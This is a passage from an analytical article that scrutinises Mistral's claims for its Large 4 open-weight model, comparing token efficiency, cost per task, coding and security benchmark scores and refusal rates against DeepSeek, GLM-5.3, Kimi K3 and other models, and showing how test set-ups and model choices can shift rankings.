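| 47% on the Coding Agent Index | GLM-5.3 | Average tokens per task |
| 51% on the Intelligence Index | The preview | Dollars per task |

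The 30% figure is the clearest. It compares two versions of one model on the same 66 tasks, and it understates the gain for anyone who pays for finished work. Since the final release also solved more of the tasks, it used about 52% fewer output tokens for each success:

1 − 0.70 × (28.3 / 41) = 0.52

Stanciuc reports the 50% figure without saying what Mistral measured. It could mean half as many tokens for the same task, or 50% more work from the same number of tokens, a saving of only a third and close to the Terminal-Bench result. Mistral may also have counted tokens per solved task, as in the calculation above. All three readings are plausible, so the figure adds little to the other figures.

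The 47% figure compares the model with a rival. It doesn't measure any change from the preview, because Mistral published no matching figure for that version. Mistral's chart shows tokens per task on a scale up to 20 million, and an agent is unlikely to write that much, so the count almost certainly includes the text the agent rereads at every step. Most of that text is cheap if it is cached, so using 47% fewer tokens need not cut the bill by 47%. Different models also split text into tokens differently, which can skew such a comparison by several per cent.

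### Was it the price or the model?

The dollar saving is the hardest to interpret. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced cost per task in June, along with time and tokens per task. Cost per task is the total price of the tokens a model uses, averaged across the tests according to their weight in the index. Tests in which the model uses tools make up 70% of that weight, so the result mostly reflects long agent tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* notes that a model that reasons more will cost more per task even at the same price per token.

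The drop from $4.21 to $2.06 is 51%. Neither the late November nor the early December results from Artificial Analysis support a 63% drop, a figure that has also circulated and would require a preview cost of about $5.57. An earlier calculation may have given a higher cost. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the firm combines each model's token counts with live measurements of how much input the servers take from their cache, so a published cost can change without a new test run.

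Changes to the index can mislead readers even more. On 26 October, Artificial Analysis listed the preview at $1.13 per task, because version 4.3 of the index had shorter or easier tasks. Comparing that figure with the final release's $2.06 would wrongly suggest that the model had become almost twice as expensive.

The prices per million tokens were as follows:

| | Input | Cached input | Output |
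|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, full price | $1.36 | $0.14 | $4.18 |
| Preview, discounted | $0.68 | $0.07 | $2.09 |
| Final release | $0.70 | $0.07 | $2.10 |

The final price is within 3% of the introductory discounted price, so Mistral in effect made the discount permanent. Early users kept paying almost the same price, while companies that had budgeted for the full price paid half of what they had planned.

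The explanation for the 51% fall therefore depends on which preview price Artificial Analysis used. If it used the full price, the preview's tokens would have cost between $2.11 and $2.17 at the final release's prices. The lower price would then explain nearly all of the fall, and the model itself would have become only 2% to 5% cheaper to run. If Artificial Analysis used the discount, the same tokens would have cost between $4.21 and $4.33, and the whole fall would come from how the model and the servers handled the tasks. If the fall was the disputed 63% instead, the model would have become just over a quarter cheaper to run based on the full preview price, or nearly two thirds cheaper based on the discount.

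Artificial Analysis does not say which price it used, but it generally uses the model maker's current price. Mistral's two-week discount should have ended around 20 October, a week before version 5 of the index appeared, so Artificial Analysis probably used the full price.

The time measurements suggest the opposite, and they are better evidence because prices don't affect them. From the preview to the final release in high mode, time per task fell by 49% in the late November results and by 40% in the early December results. Medium mode took a quarter less time than high mode and cost 32% less at identical prices. It would be very odd if the final release took 40% to 49% less time than the preview but cost only 2% to 5% less at equal prices.

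This could still happen if Mistral served the preview on machines so slow that the final release produced tokens at least 60% faster. But then preview users should also have waited much longer for an answer to begin. In late November, Artificial Analysis measured an average wait of about 64 seconds for both versions, including the reasoning before the answer.

The discounted price, or something close to it, is therefore the more likely basis, and most of the 51% is a real gain in efficiency. If both versions ran at similar speeds, the equal waits suggest that the final release uses about as many reasoning tokens as the preview before it starts to answer, and that it saves tokens over long tasks, perhaps by taking fewer steps.

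Some of the saving may come from caching on Mistral's servers rather than from the model. Cached input costs a tenth as much as new input, so raising the cached share from 80% to 90% would cut input costs by about a third. Artificial Analysis could settle this by publishing the token counts and cache rates behind the two costs.

Companies that download the weights pay for GPUs and electricity instead of paying Mistral's prices. A model that generates 30% fewer tokens lets the same machines finish more work.

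## Comparison with DeepSeek, Z.ai and other open models

The final release of Large 4 was about level in coding with the best open models available on 29 October 2026. In security it scored below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and above GLM-5.3, and in general ability it scored below both.

| Measure | Who ran the test | Large 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 | Result for Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
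| FrontierCode 2.0 | Cognition | 19.7% | 19.3% | 17.8% | Too close to call |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Artificial Analysis | 41% | 31% | 40% | Level with GLM-5.3, probably ahead of DeepSeek |
| Coding Agent Index | Artificial Analysis | 48% | No higher than GLM-5.3 | About the same | Level with GLM-5.3 |
| Human preference in coding | Surge AI, for Mistral | – | Large 4 won 56% | Large 4 won 64% | Probably ahead of GLM-5.3, less clearly of DeepSeek |
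| Cyber Index | Artificial Analysis | 51% | 57% | 36% | Behind DeepSeek, ahead of GLM-5.3 |
| Refusal rate | Mistral | 96.6% | 51% (V4 Pro) | 87% | Ahead of both |
| Intelligence Index 5.0.1 | Artificial Analysis | 26 | 33 | 32 | Behind both |

### What FrontierCode 2.0 judges

Cognition published FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October, two days before Mistral released the weights. Like version 1.1, it measures whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's changes. According to *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, and each spent over 40 hours per task.

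The requests are informal, and the agent has to work out much of what the maintainer wants. It should reuse code the project already has, follow the project's conventions and write tests that would catch real bugs. Some criteria are for thoroughness. For example, if the request describes a bug that also exists in a closely related part of the program, the agent should fix it in both places.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is different because its instructions spell out the requirements. One task is to build a faster version of part of NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. The instructions list what the new version can leave out and require it to be at least 5,000 times as fast as the original. A model could do well on tasks like this and still be poor at guessing what a colleague meant.

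An attempt at a FrontierCode task scores zero if it fails any of the blocking criteria. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, an attempt that passes them all scores between 70% and 100% in the version that Artificial Analysis runs. If Cognition's scores work the same way, Large 4's score of 19.7% means that between 20% and 28% of its attempts passed all the blocking criteria.

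Version 2.0 is much harder than version 1.1. The model solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 43.9% on version 1.1 to 19.3% on version 2.0, and Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. If Large 4's ability to explain code did not change, it scored about 44% on version 1.1, so its drop to 19.7% is in line with theirs.

The best closed models' scores fell far less. Claude Opus 5.5, the leader, went from 54.6% to 45.5%, which is still more than twice Large 4's score. Cognition wrote that open models had a lot of room for improvement, especially Western ones. Reflection AI's Beam, the other Western model in Mistral's chart, scored 2.9%.

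### Which coding leads are more than luck

On FrontierCode 2.0, Large 4 leads DeepSeek by 0.4 points, or about half a task out of 132. A second run could easily reverse their order.

Artificial Analysis runs each task in FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times. By the same reasoning as for Large 4's own gain, a lead on FrontierCode needs to be at least about 5 to 9 points to be distinguishable from chance, depending on how closely the three attempts at a task agree. On Terminal-Bench, which has half as many tasks, it needs to be at least about 10 to 17 points.

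| Rival | Large 4's lead on FrontierCode 2.0 | Large 4's lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1.9 points | 1 point |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.4 points | 10 points |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 points | 20 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5.5 points | – |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | – | 35 points |
| Beam 1.0 | 16.8 points | 38 points |

The leads over Beam and Muse Spark Open are certainly real, as is the 20-point lead over Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench. The 10-point lead over DeepSeek is borderline but probably real, since both models attempted the same tasks. The leads over GLM-5.3 are much too small to mean anything.

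Mistral's chart lists Kimi K3 at 17.3% on FrontierCode, slightly below Cognition's own figure of 17.7%. With Cognition's figure, Large 4 leads by 2.0 points, a difference that could still easily be due to chance.

Mistral claims that Large 4 is first on Terminal-Bench and tied on the Coding Agent Index, but Nolan reports the reverse. The release page lists GLM-5.3 as the leading open model on the index, so Large 4 was probably a little behind. A lead of less than about 5 points on the index could be due to chance, so both results are best described as a tie.

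Large 4 shared first place on these tests with GLM-5.3, and on FrontierCode also with DeepSeek and Kimi K3, so calling it the "best open-weight model for coding" overstates its performance on them. This is still a very good result for Mistral, whose earlier models had trailed well behind.

### What human graders preferred

Large 4 compares better with GLM-5.3 in the human trials. In Surge AI's blind trial of the final release, graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 on 64% of prompts, to Kimi K3 on 64% and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 56%. They preferred it to Claude Opus 5.5 on only 22%.

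Mistral has not said how many prompts the graders judged. About 50 would be enough to distinguish the 64% win rate against GLM-5.3 from an even split, but the 56% win rate against DeepSeek would need about 280. The win over GLM-5.3 is therefore probably real, while the win over DeepSeek could be due to chance if the graders judged fewer prompts than that.

These results are consistent with the near-ties on the automated tests, because people may prefer an answer that is clearer or better organised even when both programs work. Since Mistral paid for the trial, a repeat by a neutral party would be useful.

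The preview's ratings out of 5 are hard to compare with these win rates. Mistral reported these averages:

| Model | Average rating, preview trial |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.22 |
| Large 4 preview | 3.74 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.60 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.40 |

It is tempting to conclude that Large 4 moved from a slim lead over GLM-5.3 to a large one. But a gap in ratings can't be converted into a win rate without knowing how widely the ratings vary. Suppose each model's ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The preview's 0.14-point lead then corresponds to this chance of winning a pairing:

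chance of winning = Φ(0.14 / √(1² + 1²)) = Φ(0.10) = 54%

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. On this assumption, a rise from 54% to 64% would be good progress. But if the standard deviation were 0.28 points, the preview would already have won about 64% of pairings. A standard deviation of 0.28 is small for a five-point scale, but the relevant spread is smaller than it looks because difficult prompts lower both models' ratings.

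The Claude model used for comparison also changed. Assuming a standard deviation of 1 point, Claude Opus 5 would have beaten the preview on 63% of prompts, while Opus 5.5 beat the final release on 78%. The gap probably widened because Opus 5.5 is a better model than Opus 5. Only a direct comparison of the preview and the final release would show which one people prefer.

### Security and refusals

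Stock and a summary at the top of Mistral's release page both rank Large 4 first among open models in security, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro score higher in the Cyber Index chart on the same page.

Large 4 shares first place with MiMo on one part of the index, CyberGym-E2E. Both score 79% in the chart that Stanciuc reproduces. If the index weights its three tests equally, each model's overall score and CyberGym-E2E score are enough to calculate its average on the other two tests.

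| Model | Cyber Index | CyberGym-E2E | Average of the other two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% | 76% | 47.5% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 56% | 79% | 44.5% |
| Large 4 | 51% | 79% | 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 50% | 74% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 | 36% | 29% | 39.5% |

Large 4's 15-point lead over GLM-5.3 comes entirely from CyberGym-E2E, and GLM-5.3 is slightly ahead on the other two tests. Rounding could move each average in the last column by about a point, so the last three models in the table are nearly level there. DeepSeek leads by about 10 points, which is much more than rounding could explain.

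Large 4 is excellent at repairing memory errors but is not the best open model for finding and fixing flaws in general. Its lead over Western rivals is clearer, since Beam scores only 34% on the index.

Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests, compared with 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3, 84% for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A few answers could account for its lead over Kimi K3, but not for its much larger lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro.

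However, this chart leaves out the two models that beat Large 4 on the Cyber Index. Mistral compared Large 4's security skill with that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but its refusals with those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it gave no refusal rate for MiMo. Customers therefore can't tell from Mistral's figures which of the three strongest models is the most cautious.

### How the set-up can reverse a ranking

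The outcome of a comparison can depend on which of a rival's models a company chooses. On version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 36, two points below the Large 4 preview's 38. Yet Downing reported that the preview trailed DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Z.ai and Moonshot on the same index. These statements can both be true because DeepSeek had another model, V4.1 Flash.

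DeepSeek also kept improving its model. The version in Mistral's Terminal-Bench and Cyber Index charts has the suffix 1017, which appears to mean 17 October, 11 days after the preview opened. Mistral deserves some credit for replacing V4 Pro with this newer, stronger model in those charts.

In security, Large 4's lead over Z.ai depends on which model it is compared with. It scores 15 points higher than GLM-5.3 on the Cyber Index, but only one point higher than GLM-5.3 Flash.

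The harness matters as well. A tester can run every model in the same harness, which may happen to suit one of them better. Or the tester can use the best harness for each model, in which case the result describes a combination of model and software. Here is a made-up example:

| | Harness A | Harness B | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 62% | 58% | 62% |
| Model 2 | 60% | 65% | 65% |

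Model 1 scores higher when both models use harness A, but model 2 scores higher when each uses its best harness. Both rankings are correct, so a company can honestly publish whichever it prefers.

Franzen found a case of this in the preview's results on DeepSWE, a set of programming problems. Mistral's chart showed Large 4 first with 62%, ahead of GLM-5.3 at 61%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 57%, Qwen3.8 Max at 51% and Beam at 44%. Franzen traced the rivals' scores to public sources. Reflection AI had published the same scores for GLM-5.3, Qwen and Beam from its own comparison, and DeepSeek's score matched one that Artificial Analysis had measured with Codex, OpenAI's agent software. Large 4's score came from the private run with the unreleased harness.

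Each score may be accurate, but the chart combined results from different set-ups. Franzen writes that DeepSWE's public leaderboard "tells a different story" when each model's best published configuration is compared. A small change in test conditions could erase a one-point lead on 113 problems.

The choice of models to compare mattered here too, because the chart left out Kimi K3. Whether Kimi K3 or the preview looks like the better coder depends on the benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports 68.5% for Kimi K3 on DeepSWE, almost seven points above the preview. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the preview scored 28.3% and Kimi K3 scored 21.5%.

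Even a new version of the same benchmark can change how models rank. Kimi K3 scored 0.3 points higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on FrontierCode 1.1, but 1.6 points lower on version 2.0. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, models were tested on the older version in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin.

The last choice is the reasoning setting. Cognition reports each model at its best-scoring setting, which is fair to the models but doesn't reflect how most people use them. Large 4's Intelligence Index score of 26 is for high mode, while the DeepSeek and GLM-5.3 scores are for a setting called "max". These names don't correspond to equal amounts of thinking. In late November, an average task took Large 4 about 20 minutes, GLM-5.3 about 30 and DeepSeek about 14. GLM-5.3 thus scored higher than Large 4 but was slower, while DeepSeek scored higher and was faster.

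### Overall rank and newer models

On 22 November, Large 4 ranked eighth among the open models in Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a Japanese edition of the firm's open-weight comparison.

| Model | Company | Intelligence Index | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| Hy4 | Tencent | 35 | 774 billion | 50 billion |
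| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 33 | 552 billion | 16 billion |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 32 | 753 billion | 40 billion |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 31 | 594 billion | 17 billion |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 30 | 1 trillion | 42 billion |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | InclusionAI | 30 | 560 billion | 25 billion |
| Large 4 | Mistral | 26 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion |

The comparison lists 12 models, one from each company, so adding second models such as Kimi K3 could lower Large 4's rank. Maier found that it ranked tenth of 23 models in a comparison from early November. Mistral's claim that Large 4 is "among the world's most capable open models overall" is true only if "most capable" covers a fairly large group.

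DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores higher than Large 4 even though it has about half as many parameters and uses less than a third as many for each token. A company that runs its own copy would generally need less memory and computing power for the DeepSeek model.

Large 4's weakness must lie mostly outside coding, which makes up a quarter of the index. If the coding scores in the first table carried over to the index, DeepSeek would need to average about 11 points more than Large 4 in the other three quarters to have its seven-point lead overall, and GLM-5.3 would need to average about 9 points more. These figures are rough because the index uses a simpler harness for Terminal-Bench, but they suggest that Large 4 is strong at coding and middling elsewhere.

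Even the coding claim is probably out of date. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 20 points higher than Large 4 on the index. If the two were equal in coding, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to lead by an average of nearly 27 points in everything else, which is possible but unlikely. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro needs far more hardware, because it has more than two and a half times as many parameters to load.

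Large 4 has also lost its clearest distinction, that of being the best open-weight model from the West. Mistral made that claim in the model card, and Maier agreed on 9 November, but Thinking Machines, an American company, now has a smaller open model that scores five points higher in general ability. Large 4 is still the only European model in the comparison.

Other companies can also improve open models, including Large 4, after their release. Cognition, for example, used reinforcement learning to turn Kimi K3 into its own coding model, SWE-2. SWE-2 scores 23.9% on FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 17.7% for Kimi K3 and 19.7% for Large 4. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scores 27.3%, compared with 21.5% for Kimi K3 and 41% for Large 4.

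Amplifying's *Coding Models Index* lists a new flagship from Z.ai, GLM-5.4, which passes text through the same 28 layers twice. Z.ai first offered it through its coding subscription, so it will compete with Large 4 as an open model only if Z.ai publishes the weights. The 22 November comparison omits Amazon's open-weight Ergo, so it doesn't show whether Large 4 has fallen behind a second American model.
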